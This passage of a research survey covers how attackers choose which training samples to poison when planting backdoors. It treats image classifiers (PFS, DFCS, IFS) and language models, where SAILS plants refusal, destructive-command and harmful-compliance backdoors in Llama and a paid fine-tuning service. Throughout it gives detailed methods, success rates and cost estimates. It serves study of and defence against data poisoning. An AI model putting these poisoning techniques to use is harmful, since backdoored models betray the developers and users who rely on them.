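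On GTSRB, the two-class surrogate beat the many-class one in 17 of 18 combinations and never did worse than random choice, while the many-class surrogate did worse than random choice in 10. On CIFAR-10, the two-class surrogate was ahead in only 11 of 18. In a 2024 preprint, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that training a many-class surrogate focuses less on the supplier's class because the model must also learn to tell the outside classes apart, which makes its loss less reliable for identifying the hard images in the supplier's class.

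A further test partly supports this. On ResNet-18, with 500 altered CIFAR-10 images and the wave trigger, raising the number of outside classes from 10 to 200 lowered the many-class surrogate's success rate from 81% to 71%. The two-class surrogate's rate rose from 79% to 81%. On GTSRB, the same change made little difference with ResNet-18. The problem there may be that road signs look so different from a fish or a church that the surrogate separates almost all of them easily, which would leave little variation in loss to rank them by.

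### Choosing the samples and the trigger together

Every selector so far ignores the trigger, so the attacker misses any gain from choosing pictures that suit the trigger. Wu and colleagues try to capture some of this gain with three additions to the surrogate method. Their attacker sees the whole training set, as in Gao and colleagues' work, and keeps all the labels correct.

The first addition considers which mistakes the surrogate makes as well as how many. If it forgets an aeroplane three times and calls it a bird each time, the forgetting count is 3. An aeroplane that it mistakes once for a bird, once for a ship and once for a frog has the same count, but Wu and colleagues prefer the second picture. Their score is

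score(x) = Σ w(c) · N(x, c), with w(c) = 1 − g(T(c)) / Σ g(T),

where N(x, c) is the number of times the surrogate mistakes x for class c, T(c) is the total number of such mistakes over the whole target class, and the sums run over the wrong classes. The function g controls how strongly the score favours rare mistakes.

Suppose the surrogate mistakes aeroplanes for birds 60 times, for ships 30 times and for frogs 10 times. If g(T) = T, the weights are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so the first aeroplane scores 1.2 and the second scores 2.0. If g(T) = T², the bird weight drops to 0.22 and the first aeroplane scores 0.65, while the second still scores 2.0. A plausible reason for preferring variety is that the trigger later has to work on images from every class, so it helps if the model has learned it alongside features from several of them.

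With 500 altered images on CIFAR-10, using the best version of this score instead of plain forgetting events raised the success rate from 72% to 82% with the patch trigger and from 71% to 85% with the blended one. With 100 altered images on CIFAR-100, the gains were 21 points with the patch and 10 with the blended trigger. But the best g changed from test to test, so an attacker who had to choose one version in advance would gain less than these figures suggest. With the patch on CIFAR-10, one version reached 69%, which is worse than plain forgetting events.

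Wu and colleagues argue that trigger size determines the best g, with larger triggers needing more emphasis on variety. When they blended triggers of four sizes into the images, squaring the totals worked best for the two larger sizes and g(T) = T worked best for the two smaller ones. The differences were small, though. For one of the smaller sizes, the logarithmic version was only 0.1 points behind g(T) = T. They acknowledge that finding the right combination still depends largely on trial and error.

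Their second addition makes the trigger harder for a person to see. For a patch, it picks images whose pixels already resemble the patch where it will go. For triggers that cover the whole image, it picks the images whose edges and textures change least when the trigger is added, which tend to have busy backgrounds. This sometimes strengthens the backdoor as well. With 1,250 altered images and the blended trigger, it raised the success rate from 52% to 74% without also selecting for difficulty. Wu and colleagues suggest that a trigger competes less with the image's own features when it resembles them.

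In the third addition, the attacker can make the trigger stronger in blue and weaker in green, because people notice changes in blue less than changes in green. The attacker then helps to hide the stronger trigger by avoiding images in which it would stand out.

These additions can work against each other, because the hardest images are not always the ones that hide the trigger best. With 500 altered images, selecting hard images and recolouring the trigger gave attack success rates of 86% for the patch and 84% for the blended trigger. When the attacker also selected for concealment, both rates fell to about 78%. An attacker who expects a person to inspect the images may accept the lower success rate.

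Selecting for difficulty requires data from the other classes, but the other two additions require only the supplier's own pictures and the trigger, so the supplier could use them. Together they raised the patch's success rate from 20% to 59% and the blended trigger's from 53% to 71% in the same tests. Combining them with the encoder's score might work better still, but Wu and colleagues' main experiments don't include an encoder-based selector.

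## Which samples does an attacker choose when it can change the labels?

A tamperer that can relabel samples can poison images from every class except the target. On CIFAR-10, its pool has 45,000 images, compared with the supplier's 5,000. FUS, RD and most other selectors for this attacker train a surrogate first, but two need only a pretrained encoder. Li, Sun and colleagues' Proxy attack-Free Strategy (PFS) measures how far the trigger moves an image's features. Distributional Feature Coverage Sample Selection (DFCS), which Yang and colleagues released as a preprint in August 2026, does not use the trigger and selects images that together represent the pool.

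### Images whose features barely move

PFS compares each candidate with its own triggered version. The attacker runs both through the encoder φ and computes their cosine similarity,

s(x) = φ(x) · φ(τ(x)) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(τ(x))‖),

where τ(x) is the image x with the trigger added. This is 1 minus the cosine distance, so a score near 1 means that the trigger hardly changes the features. If an image's features move from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.28), it scores 0.96. If they move from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1), it scores 0.6. PFS discards the low scorers and fills the budget by drawing at random from the rest.

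The argument for high scores comes from active learning. A model learning to separate two classes gains most from examples that lie close together but have different labels, because the boundary has to pass between them. A clean image of a cat labelled "cat" and the same image with a trigger, labelled "aeroplane", are such a pair if their features are nearly the same. Only the trigger distinguishes them, so a model that fits both labels has to respond to the trigger. The argument is strongest when the clean image stays in the training set. But in the tests by Yang and colleagues, the poisoned copy replaces the original, so the contrast has to come from other clean images that resemble it.

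Similarity alone is a poor basis for choosing samples. Li, Sun and colleagues found that taking only the most similar images produced weaker attacks than random choice, and they blamed the lack of variety among those images. The low-curvature images in the FUS++ experiments showed the same pattern. Images whose features change little when a particular trigger is added probably have a lot else in common.

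A random draw adds variety but doesn't guarantee an even spread. If the retained images formed 20 clusters of equal size and the attacker drew 20 images, each cluster would have about a 36% chance of contributing nothing. The draw would miss about seven clusters on average and take two or more images from several others.

Yang and colleagues reran PFS with a recent public encoder, DINOv3, on three image datasets with two triggers each. PFS beat random selection in five of the six settings, by between 0.7 and 15 percentage points, and fell slightly behind in the sixth. These figures may understate how well PFS can work, because Li, Sun and colleagues mainly used an encoder trained on the victim's own dataset.

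### One image per cluster

DFCS makes the spread deliberate. It works in four steps:

1. Remove the target class from the candidate pool.
2. Run every remaining image through a frozen encoder and scale its feature vector to length one.
3. Run k-means with as many clusters as there are images in the budget.
4. Take the image nearest the centre of each cluster.

The attacker then adds the trigger to the chosen images and relabels them. The number of clusters equals the number of images the attacker can poison, so to poison three more, it has to cluster the pool again rather than take the next three from a ranking. The new selection may be entirely different.

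DFCS looks for a set with good coverage, which means a low *coverage error*:

Δ₂(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖hᵢ − hₛ‖².

Here S is the chosen set, n is the number of candidates, hᵢ is the scaled feature vector of candidate i, and the minimum runs over the chosen images s. Checking every possible set would take too long, so DFCS approximates the solution with k-means.

Suppose each candidate has a single feature, the candidates lie at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 20, and the budget is 2. k-means puts 0, 1 and 2 in one cluster, centred at 1, and the other four in a second cluster, centred at 13.25. DFCS takes 1 and 12, the candidates nearest these centres. The squared distances from the seven candidates to their nearest chosen point are 1, 0, 1, 4, 1, 0 and 64, so the coverage error is 71/7, or about 10.1.

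Another common rule is *farthest-first*, which starts from one candidate and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything chosen so far. Starting from 0, it picks 20 next. These two points cover the ends of the line, but the group at 10 to 12 is far from both, and the coverage error is about 35.7.

The nearest image to a centre is the best representative of its cluster in an exact sense. For any candidate s in a cluster with centre μ,

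Σ ‖hᵢ − hₛ‖² = Σ ‖hᵢ − μ‖² + m ‖hₛ − μ‖²,

where the sums run over the m members of the cluster. The first term on the right is the same whichever member the attacker picks, so the total is smallest for the one closest to the centre. In the second cluster above, choosing 12 gives 62.75 + 4 × 1.25² = 69, while choosing 11 gives 83. Yang and colleagues also prove that replacing the centres with real images can at most double the average squared distance within the clusters.

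### Why a representative set might make good poison

A chosen image can represent its neighbours well and still have the wrong weight. Each poisoned image appears once in the training set, whether it stands for three candidates or three thousand. Yang and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, the *mass mismatch*:

Γ(S) = Σ |wₛ − 1/B|,

where B is the budget and wₛ is the share of candidates whose nearest chosen image is s. In the example, 1 represents three of the seven candidates and 12 represents four, so Γ is |3/7 − 1/2| + |4/7 − 1/2|, or 0.14. If the attacker had chosen 11 and 20, then 11 would represent six candidates and Γ would be 0.71.

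Proposition 1 in their paper connects both quantities to the backdoor. It begins with an estimate of what each candidate would contribute. For a triggered test image x, let

Aₓ(i) = −qₓ · dᵢ.

The vector dᵢ is the change in the loss gradient when the attacker replaces candidate i with its triggered and relabelled copy. The vector qₓ is the gradient, with respect to the model's weights, of the margin by which the model favours the target class on x. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights against the loss gradient. A large positive Aₓ(i) means that poisoning candidate i should increase this margin on x.

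Leaving out the step size, which multiplies both sides, the proposition is

|average of Aₓ over the pool − average of Aₓ over S| ≤ L √Δ₂(S) + M Γ(S).

If the chosen images cover the pool closely and represent groups of similar size, they have about the same average effect as the whole pool would have. M is an upper limit on the size of Aₓ for any chosen image. L comes from a smoothness assumption, |Aₓ(i) − Aₓ(j)| ≤ L ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖, which limits how quickly the effect can change as the features change.

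The first step of the proof replaces each candidate's effect with that of its nearest chosen image. By the smoothness assumption, this changes the average by at most L times the mean distance, and so by at most L √Δ₂. In the resulting average, each chosen image is weighted by the number of candidates it represents. The second step gives every chosen image the same weight, as real training does, which changes the average by at most M Γ.

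The smoothness assumption is strong because it requires pictures that the encoder places close together to have similar effects on the backdoor, even though the encoder was built without any knowledge of the trigger or the victim. Two very similar photographs could have different effects if, for example, a patch in the corner covers a dog's ear in one and plain grass in the other. For a finite pool, some value of L satisfies the assumption unless two candidates have identical features but different effects. However, if L is large, the bound is too loose to be useful.

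The bound can be loose even when L is small. In the example, let each candidate's effect equal its position, so that L is 1. The average effect is 8 for the pool, 6.5 for the DFCS choice and 10 for the farthest-first choice, so the two choices have errors of 1.5 and 2. The proposition allows errors of up to 4.9 and 8.8. These bounds rank the two choices correctly here, but greatly exaggerate the difference between them.

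The proposition is about matching the pool's average effect, but the attacker wants the strongest effect. If a few candidates were much better poison than the rest, choosing only those would be better for the attacker, even though they would match the average badly. The analysis also considers only a small change to the weights from one fixed starting point, not a full training run. Yang and colleagues present the analysis as a motivation for DFCS and measure attack success separately.

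A simpler reason to want a representative set is that the trigger has to work on all kinds of images. *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of an uneven selection in experiments with faint triggers. With a blended trigger at 5% strength on ImageNet-10, FUS reached an overall success rate of 49.5%, but under 30% for images from several classes. The paper's own selector, IFS, takes the same number of images from each class. It reached 57.5% overall and more than 50% in every class.

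IFS differs from FUS in more than class balance, so Wei and colleagues also tested balance by itself. At 10% strength, adding it to their influence-based selector raised the success rate slightly, from 64.5% to 67.3% on ImageNet-10 and from 79.9% to 81.9% on Raf-db, a set of photographs of facial expressions.

### DFCS against six other selectors

Yang and colleagues compared DFCS with random choice and five published selectors on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Every selector had the same candidate pool, trigger, budget and victim training. They ran each combination five times, choosing the images and training the victim again each time. They used the same five random seeds for every selector so that the runs could be compared in pairs.

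The table gives the mean attack success rate in percent for a patch or a blended trigger, with the number of altered images in brackets. The last column gives the average time needed to choose the images on CIFAR-10.

| Selector | CIFAR-10, patch (20) | CIFAR-10, blended (20) | Tiny ImageNet, patch (150) | Tiny ImageNet, blended (100) | Imagenette, patch (23) | Imagenette, blended (94) | Seconds |
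|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.2 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 93.3 | 68.3 | 86.3 | < 1 |
| FUS | 86.1 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 78.7 | 92.6 | 3,542 |
| RD | 91.1 | 92.8 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 354 |
| PFS | 85.7 | 93.7 | 83.4 | 93.9 | 83.4 | 89.5 | 43 |
| HFE | 84.3 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 93.9 | 84.5 | 89.1 | 2 |
| IFS | 86.2 | 89.4 | 91.1 | 94.2 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 2,828 |
| DFCS | 98.3 | 96.4 | 93.8 | 98.2 | 96.1 | 95.0 | 21 |

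DFCS came first in all six settings, beating the runner-up by 2.4 to 8.7 points. Mean accuracy on clean images stayed within a point of an unpoisoned model's.

Five runs are enough to support the larger leads. With the patch on CIFAR-10, DFCS led RD by 7.3 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 4.1 points respectively. The smallest lead, over FUS with the blended trigger on Imagenette, could easily be chance, since the standard deviations were 2.0 and 3.2. Yang and colleagues treat all these figures as descriptive and don't claim statistical significance. Still, DFCS came first all six times, which would be unlikely if it were no better than its rivals.

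DFCS is also fast. Of the 21 seconds it took on CIFAR-10, clustering the features took only 0.16, and most of the rest went to running the images through the encoder. PFS took about twice as long on each dataset, which makes sense because it encodes every image both with and without the trigger. On Tiny ImageNet, DFCS needed 47 seconds, while FUS needed more than five hours. Despite the extra computing time, FUS averaged 87.6% over the six settings, while HFE, which takes seconds, averaged 87.8%.

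The table leaves out LPS and FUS++, which both beat FUS in earlier work. The ranking of the older methods also seems to depend on who tests them. Wei and colleagues found that IFS usually beat RD when they poisoned 1% of the data, but RD beat IFS in five of the six settings above, most of which had much smaller budgets. Each paper's new method did best in that paper's own tests, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

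The absolute success rates don't carry over to other setups. When Zhu and colleagues poisoned 27 CIFAR-10 images with a patch trigger, random choice, FUS and LPS all had success rates below 1%. Random choice reached 63% only when they poisoned 108 images. Yang and colleagues reached 81% with 20 random images, so their trigger or training recipe must have made the backdoor far easier to learn. Zhu and colleagues argue that very few copies of a fixed trigger don't contain enough information to plant a backdoor, whichever images carry them. DFCS may well fail in those conditions too.

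Yang and colleagues varied the victim's training for the CIFAR-10 patch attack. DFCS reached 93 to 98% with the SGD optimiser and 86 to 92% with Adam. It beat RD on all four victim networks they tried, reaching 97 to 99% on the three convolutional networks and about 90% on a transformer. It also had the highest mean for each of the ten target classes. The hardest class was frogs, where DFCS reached about 89%, RD 70% and random choice 45%. Changing the encoder made only a small difference.

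They varied the budget much less, from 17 to 20 images, so these tests don't show whether the lead would last with larger budgets. They acknowledge that they studied only image classification, with fixed low budgets, false labels and public encoders. They leave clean-label attacks and a wider range of triggers and defences to future work.

### Class mix, spread and typical images

DFCS's advantage over random choice could come from taking more images from useful classes, spreading them more evenly, or choosing typical ones. Yang and colleagues used three controls to separate these explanations, testing the patch on CIFAR-10 with 20 altered images.

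The first control chose images at random but took the same number from each class as DFCS. DFCS beat it by 11.0 points. The second kept the DFCS clusters but took a random member of each instead of the one nearest the centre, and DFCS beat it by 7.4 points. DFCS won all five paired runs against each of these controls. The third control kept the number of images per class but clustered each class separately. DFCS beat it by only 1.4 points and won four of the five runs, so clustering the whole pool at once doesn't seem to matter much.

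Subtracting these gaps from the DFCS result gives about 87% for the first control and 91% for the second, against 81% for unrestricted random choice. The class mix therefore accounts for about 6 of the 17 points that DFCS gains over random choice, drawing from separate clusters accounts for another 3 or 4, and taking the image nearest each centre accounts for about 7. This breakdown is rough because each figure is based on five runs. The largest single share of the gain seems to come from choosing typical images, although the paper is titled *Diversity Matters*.

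The geometric measurements give weaker support. Yang and colleagues drew ten sets of 20 images with each of eleven selectors and controls, and estimated the effects in Proposition 1 using the last layer of a clean model. Selectors with a higher coverage error tended to have a higher coverage-related error in the estimated effect, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation between mass mismatch and its matching error was 0.45, which could easily arise by chance with only eleven averages.

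DFCS had the lowest values of both quantities, but its coverage error was only 14% lower than that of random images in the same class proportions. Twenty images can't lie close to 45,000 others in a space with hundreds of dimensions, however well the attacker chooses them. This fairly small improvement in coverage accompanied an 11-point gain in attack success, and the proposition doesn't explain why the gain was so large.

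### Average coverage against worst-case coverage

The choice of clustering method hardly matters as long as the method is designed to represent the pool on average. Yang and colleagues replaced k-means with four other clustering methods, and all of them reached mean success rates of about 95% or more. One of these, k-medoids, uses real images as centres throughout, while DFCS first computes centres that need not be real images and looks for real images afterwards. k-medoids did a little worse, and some of the others took far longer than k-means for no clear benefit.

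The exception was *k-center*, which tries to minimise the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen image. Its mean success rate was about 51%, which is 30 percentage points below random choice in the same setting, even though it chooses images that differ greatly from one another. Its success rate also varied widely between runs.

A worst-case objective gives isolated candidates great importance. In a pool of 45,000 photographs, one strange picture can determine the largest distance, and the selector can reduce that distance only by choosing that picture or one near it. A selector limited to 20 choices can use most of them on such cases. Yang and colleagues explain it this way, arguing that k-center uses scarce slots on thinly populated regions.

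Some of the loss may come from the way k-center is usually computed. Finding the exact optimum is hard, so programs often use farthest-first, which guarantees only that the largest distance is at most twice the smallest possible. In the earlier example, farthest-first picks 0 and 20, which leaves the candidate at 10 a distance of 10 from both. DFCS picks 1 and 12, which leaves no candidate more than 8 away, so its largest distance is smaller too. A more exact version of k-center might therefore lose less, though its choices would still shift towards isolated images.

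### Typical images with false labels

The clean-label rule of Nguyen and colleagues instead picks the most unusual images. Both rules are consistent with the shortcut explanation, because a false label changes which images are hard for a model to fit.

Suppose a clean model gives the label "aeroplane" a 95% probability for an image of an ordinary aeroplane and 40% for an image of an odd-looking one. In a clean-label attack both images keep that label, so their losses are 0.05 and 0.92. The attacker chooses the odd-looking one because its loss is higher.

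Suppose the attacker relabels cats as aeroplanes. The clean model gives an ordinary cat a 0.1% probability of being an aeroplane, and an odd-looking cat 10%. Their losses under the false label are 6.9 and 2.3. Relabelling has made both cats hard to fit, and the ordinary one is now harder. The attacker no longer needs to look for hard samples, so it can choose samples that cover the different kinds of image on which the trigger has to work.

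Odd images may have a second disadvantage when the label is false. If a strange cat is labelled "aeroplane", the network can link that label to whatever makes the cat strange, without using the trigger. An ordinary cat resembles thousands of clean images labelled "cat", so the trigger is the main thing that sets it apart. This would help explain why k-center did worse than random choice, although Yang and colleagues did not test it.

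Wei and colleagues provide separate evidence that typical images work well with false labels. They trained a small network on two classes of artificial data, sorted the samples in one class by their distance from the class average, and estimated how much each would help the backdoor if it carried the trigger. The samples closest to the average generally helped most.

They then used this finding to speed up IFS on real images. Limiting the selector to the tenth of each class nearest the class average raised the success rate from 64.5% to 68.9% on ImageNet-10 and from 79.9% to 83.2% on Raf-db, and calculating influence scores took a tenth of the computation. The unrestricted selector could have chosen the same images, so selecting by influence score from the whole class must have produced worse choices. Adding class balance raised the rates further, to 70.9% and 84.9%.

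In tests by Yang and colleagues, RD was on average the strongest of the older selectors, which also fits this account. RD favours images for which the model's output is far from the target class, and an ordinary cat is usually further from "aeroplane" than an odd one. But these comparisons come from different papers with different triggers and budgets. A direct test would compare choosing typical images with choosing odd ones from the same set, first with true labels and then with false ones.

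## Is it enough to score samples one at a time?

Most of the selectors described so far score each candidate separately and fill the budget with the top-ranked ones. This assumes that a sample helps the attack by the same amount whatever else the attacker poisons. Earlier results cast doubt on that assumption. The images with the lowest curvature made poor poison as a group, as did those whose features moved least, and DFCS did well by clustering the pool and choosing the whole set together. Muhamed and colleagues tested the assumption directly on language models, with sets of two to nine poisoned examples.

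They planted three backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the *refusal* backdoor, a fixed phrase in the prompt makes the model refuse harmless requests. In the *command* backdoor, the same phrase makes it answer with a destructive computer command. In the *compliance* backdoor, a passphrase makes it agree to harmful requests. The small version of each experiment mixes 4, 5 or 2 poisoned examples with 100 or 200 clean ones. The full version mixes 9, 9 or 5 with about 1,000 clean ones and trains for twice as many epochs.

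Muhamed and colleagues chose the smallest budgets at which the attacks began to work, where the choice of examples should matter most. In the full refusal experiment, the nine examples that a standard scoring method ranked highest gave a success rate of 3 to 6%, while the best set of nine reached 80%.

### Scoring an example by its gradient

The standard method in that comparison was an influence score, which here estimates how much an example would change the *triggered loss*. The triggered loss is the model's average loss on held-out prompts that contain the trigger, with the attacker's target response treated as the correct answer. A lower triggered loss means a stronger backdoor.

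The simplest influence scores compare gradients. Let r be the gradient of the triggered loss with respect to the model's weights, and gᵢ the gradient of the loss on poisoned example i. A small training step on example i moves the weights by −ηgᵢ, where η is the step size. This lowers the triggered loss by about η r · gᵢ, so examples with a large dot product r · gᵢ should lower it most. Some versions use cosine similarity instead, so that an example can't score high just because its gradient is large.

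An *influence function* also accounts for how the rest of the training data counteracts a sample's effect on the weights. Its score is r · H⁻¹gᵢ, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Suppose a model has two weights, r is (2, 1), and two candidates have gradients (3, 0) and (1, 2). Their dot products with r are 6 and 4, so the first candidate scores higher. Now suppose the training loss has curvature 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second, so H⁻¹ divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The scores become 0.6 and 2.2. The second candidate now scores higher because changing the first weight raises the loss on the clean data much more than changing the second.

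H has a row and a column for every trained weight, which makes it far too large to compute for a language model. *TRAK* is a popular approximation. It compresses each gradient by random projection, to 512 numbers in most of these experiments, and replaces H with

F = GᵀG / n + δI.

The rows of G are the compressed gradients of n clean examples, I is the identity matrix, and the small constant δ makes F invertible. The score is then r · F⁻¹gᵢ, with r and gᵢ compressed in the same way.

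### Wrong scores and wrong sums

The estimate for a single example may be inaccurate because it uses gradients from one point in training, while fine-tuning changes the weights over many epochs. Muhamed and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the model with each candidate as the only poisoned example. The rank correlation between TRAK's scores and the measured results was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for command and −0.17 for compliance. TRAK's top 100 candidates included 25, 19 and 3 of the true top 100, respectively. A random ranking would have included 11 to 13.

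Even perfect scores for single examples can mislead an attacker who adds them up. The success of a poison set S can be written as

R(S) = c + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

Here c is a constant, zᵢ is 1 if example i is in the set and 0 otherwise, and aᵢ is the example's own effect. The second sum runs over pairs, and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having i and j together. Further terms cover groups of three or more. A ranking uses only the aᵢ. Two examples are *redundant* if bᵢⱼ is negative, meaning their combined effect is less than the sum of their separate effects, and *complementary* if it is positive.

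Suppose candidates A, B, C and D have individual effects of 20, 18, 10 and 9 percentage points. A and B are redundant, so their pair term is −15. C and D are complementary, so theirs is +20. All other terms are zero. An attacker who can use two examples and ranks them individually picks A and B, expecting 38 points but getting 23. C and D would have given 39. More accurate individual scores wouldn't help, because these are already exact.

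Muhamed and colleagues saw something similar with the small refusal backdoor. They built a set greedily, trying every remaining candidate in a real fine-tuning run at each step and keeping the best addition. The success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that had done best alone reached 49% together, and four copies of the single best example gave 0%.

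The jump from 0% to 76% could happen even if the examples did not interact and their effects on the loss simply added up. The success rate counts only answers in which the model produces the target response, so it can stay at zero while the triggered loss falls steadily, then rise suddenly. The other two results are much harder to explain this way. If effects on the loss added up and success followed the loss, no other set of four candidates could beat the four best single examples, and four copies of the best one would do at least as well as any set.

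### What strong sets have in common

The strongest sets covered a mix of subjects. The greedy refusal set, for example, included astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events. This fits the earlier explanation for class balance in image attacks, that the trigger has to work on inputs of every kind.

Some examples were still useful in many combinations. One candidate appeared in 16 of the 22 strongest refusal sets. But which candidates were useful depended on what the attacker wanted the model to do. None of the ten candidates most typical of strong refusal sets were among the best candidates for the command backdoor, even though both attacks used the same pool and trigger. An attacker who changes the target response may therefore have to choose samples again.

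A simple repair for one-at-a-time scores is to penalise resemblance. Muhamed and colleagues added examples one by one, each time taking the candidate with the highest value of

(1 − w) · TRAK(i) − w · max cos(gᵢ, gⱼ),

where the maximum runs over the examples j already in the set and w sets the strength of the penalty. In the full refusal experiment, this raised the success rate from the 3 to 6% mentioned above to 76% at the best setting. With the command backdoor, the best setting reached only 49%. Using the penalty alone, without TRAK's scores, did worse on refusal than using TRAK alone, so variety helps only among examples that are individually suitable.

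### Learning from whole sets

Muhamed and colleagues' own method, SAILS (Set-level Audit-Informed Iterative Learned Selection), replaces the gradient formulas with a model that learns from real attempts. One *run* here means fine-tuning the victim model on the clean data plus a complete poison set, then measuring the result. In the standard set-up, SAILS works like this:

1. Draw 500 poison sets at random, do a run for each and record the triggered loss.
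2. Train a scorer on the results. The scorer is DistilBERT, a small pretrained text encoder, with an added output layer. It reads the texts of all the examples in a set as one input and predicts the triggered loss.
3. Propose 500,000 new sets at random.
4. Score all of them with the encoder, which takes about five minutes.
5. Audit ten sets with real runs, taking eight from the top of the ranking and two at random.
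6. Retrain the scorer on every result so far and return to step 3. When the runs are used up, keep the audited set that did best.

This encoder is trained further to learn which combinations of texts poison a model effectively, whereas the encoders in earlier sections were frozen and measured only resemblance. It needs no access to the victim model's weights or gradients. It predicts triggered loss rather than success rate because 82% of random refusal sets had a success rate of exactly 0%, which gives a scorer little to learn from.

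The scorer only has to get one strong set anywhere on the shortlist, because real runs decide the final choice. Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on the success an attacker can lose by auditing only a top-ranked shortlist instead of every proposed set. The loss is at most the amount by which the scorer underrates the best proposed set, plus the smallest amount by which it overrates any set on the shortlist.

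Suppose the best proposed set would succeed 80% of the time, but the scorer predicts 70% and leaves it off the shortlist. The shortlist holds one set with a predicted rate of 90% and a true rate of 50%, and another with a predicted rate of 75% and a true rate of 72%. The scorer underrates the best set by 10 points and overrates the second shortlisted set by 3, so the limit on the loss is 13 points. The actual loss is 8 points, because the audit finds the set with the 72% true rate. The badly overrated set only wastes a run. The limit doesn't cover stronger sets that the random proposals missed.

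Retraining matters because the search concentrates on sets unlike those in the first 500 runs. Ten sets out of 500,000 are the top 0.002%, and 500 random sets have only about a 1% chance of including one from that range. The success rate was about 3 to 8 points higher with retraining on the audited sets than with the same number of runs on random sets.

### The comparison at equal budgets

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the small experiments. The influence score is a version of TRAK that also compares the candidates' features with those of triggered prompts. It had the best average among the influence scores in the main comparison.

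| Method | Runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets, mean | 1,500 | 4 | 39 | 28 | 24 |
| Influence score, best of top 10 | 10 | 42 | 47 | 31 | 40 |
| Influence score, best of top 1,500 | 1,500 | 58 | 68 | 41 | 56 |
| Random sets, best | 1,500 | 39 | 76 | 52 | 56 |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72 | 92 | 67 | 77 |
| Greedy construction | 1,600–4,500 | 76 | 97 | 61 | 78 |

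The influence score is useful with only ten runs, but with 1,500 it does no better on average than trying random sets and keeping the best, even though it requires the victim's gradients and random search doesn't. SAILS beats both by 21 points. That lead is slightly inflated, because Muhamed and colleagues report the strongest version of SAILS for each backdoor. Using the search described above for all three backdoors gave 67%, 88% and 62%, an average of 72%.

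Muhamed and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to interactions between examples, but one of their own tests suggests that interactions may matter less. They replaced the text encoder with a linear regression on the average of the examples' feature vectors from the victim model. For sets of a fixed size, this scorer is additive, meaning each example contributes a fixed amount whatever else is in the set. They trained it on about 500 runs, used it to rank 300 new sets and measured how strong its top ten were. By triggered loss, it closed about 85% of the gap between random choice and the best possible ranking, compared with about 82% for the text encoder and about 87% for a network designed to model pairs. The additive scorer was clearly behind only on the compliance backdoor.

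Scoring examples one at a time can work well if the scores come from training runs on whole sets. Such a score reflects what an example adds, on average, when it is trained alongside others, whereas TRAK estimates the effect of the example alone. Random sets also seldom contain near-copies, so it rarely matters that additive scores can't account for redundancy. The main weakness of the usual influence scores may be that they predict the results of real training poorly, a problem that interactions between examples make worse.

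### Searching harder with a bad score

An unreliable score can become more misleading when the attacker has more candidates to choose from. In another refusal experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used two poisoned examples and SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters. When they enlarged the pool from 900 candidates to 50,000, the TRAK scores of the selected sets rose, but the success rate of the best of TRAK's top ten sets fell from 36% to 16%.

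The best of many random sets reached about 44% with either pool, so the larger pool wasn't worse. It contained more strong candidates but also more with badly inflated scores, and a selector that takes the top of the ranking tends to pick the inflated ones. SAILS improved from 60% to 68% with the larger pool because its audits expose overrated sets and the scorer then learns from them.

Rewriting the poisoned texts to raise their TRAK scores was equally unreliable. The scores roughly doubled for all three Llama backdoors. The success rate rose from 38% to 69% for refusal but stayed between 9 and 13% for the other two.

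SAILS's scorer has the same weakness when it isn't retrained. Muhamed and colleagues trained a language model to write poisoned examples that the scorer would rate highly. With a fixed scorer, the success rate on SmolLM stalled at 28%. Retraining the scorer during the process raised the rate to 56%, still below the 68% SAILS reached by choosing from existing examples.

### Larger runs and other models

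A small run takes about 3 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and a full one about 40. Muhamed and colleagues therefore trained the scorer on about 1,500 small runs, used it to rank sets for the full experiments, and audited only about ten sets in full runs. SAILS's success rates were 80% for refusal, 69% for command and 58% for compliance. Random search with the same total computing time reached 58%, 49% and 48%. A greedy version of TRAK, using the better of two variants for each backdoor, reached 48%, 43% and 56%, so SAILS led it by only 2 points on compliance. On refusal, TRAK with the best setting of the resemblance penalty came within 4 points of SAILS.

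Transfer to other victim models was much weaker. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned nine other models on each of ten sets that SAILS had chosen for the original Llama model and each of ten random sets, then compared the best SAILS set with the best random set for each model. The SAILS set had the lower triggered loss on six of the nine models for refusal, six for compliance and four for command. It therefore won 16 of 27 comparisons, close to the half expected by chance.

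Many of the differences were also tiny. For refusal, eight of the nine were 0.04 or less. The exception was a close relative of the original model, on which the best SAILS set had a loss of 0.26 and the best random set 0.42. For command, one random set did far better than any SAILS set on the Mistral model, with a loss of 0.006 against 0.438. These losses don't show how often the attacks would have worked. An attacker who didn't know the victim's model couldn't tell which of the ten sets would work best on it.

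### Can a real attacker do this?

Muhamed and colleagues estimate that 1,500 small runs and the scoring cost only about $75 to $150, for roughly 76 hours on one graphics processor. Imitating the victim's training well is harder, because the attacker needs the same base model or a close relative, a realistic sample of the clean data and similar training settings. The supplier described at the start of the report would usually have none of these. A tamperer who knows that a developer fine-tunes a particular public model is much better placed to imitate the training.

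Some companies also offer fine-tuning as a paid service, which lets an attacker test an attack on a large model without seeing its weights. Muhamed and colleagues tried this on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, by mixing two poisoned examples with 200 clean ones. After 200 runs, SAILS had found a pair with a 72% success rate. Random pairs averaged 16%, and the best of 200 random pairs reached 46%.

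An attack that succeeds in rehearsal may not work equally well in the developer's training run, even if the model is the same. The main experiments used all the training data in every update, which makes results reproducible, but developers normally use small batches. With small batches, SAILS's sets still outperformed the influence scores, though results varied considerably between repetitions. The attacks were also sensitive to the amount of clean data.

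### How many poisoned samples does a large model need?

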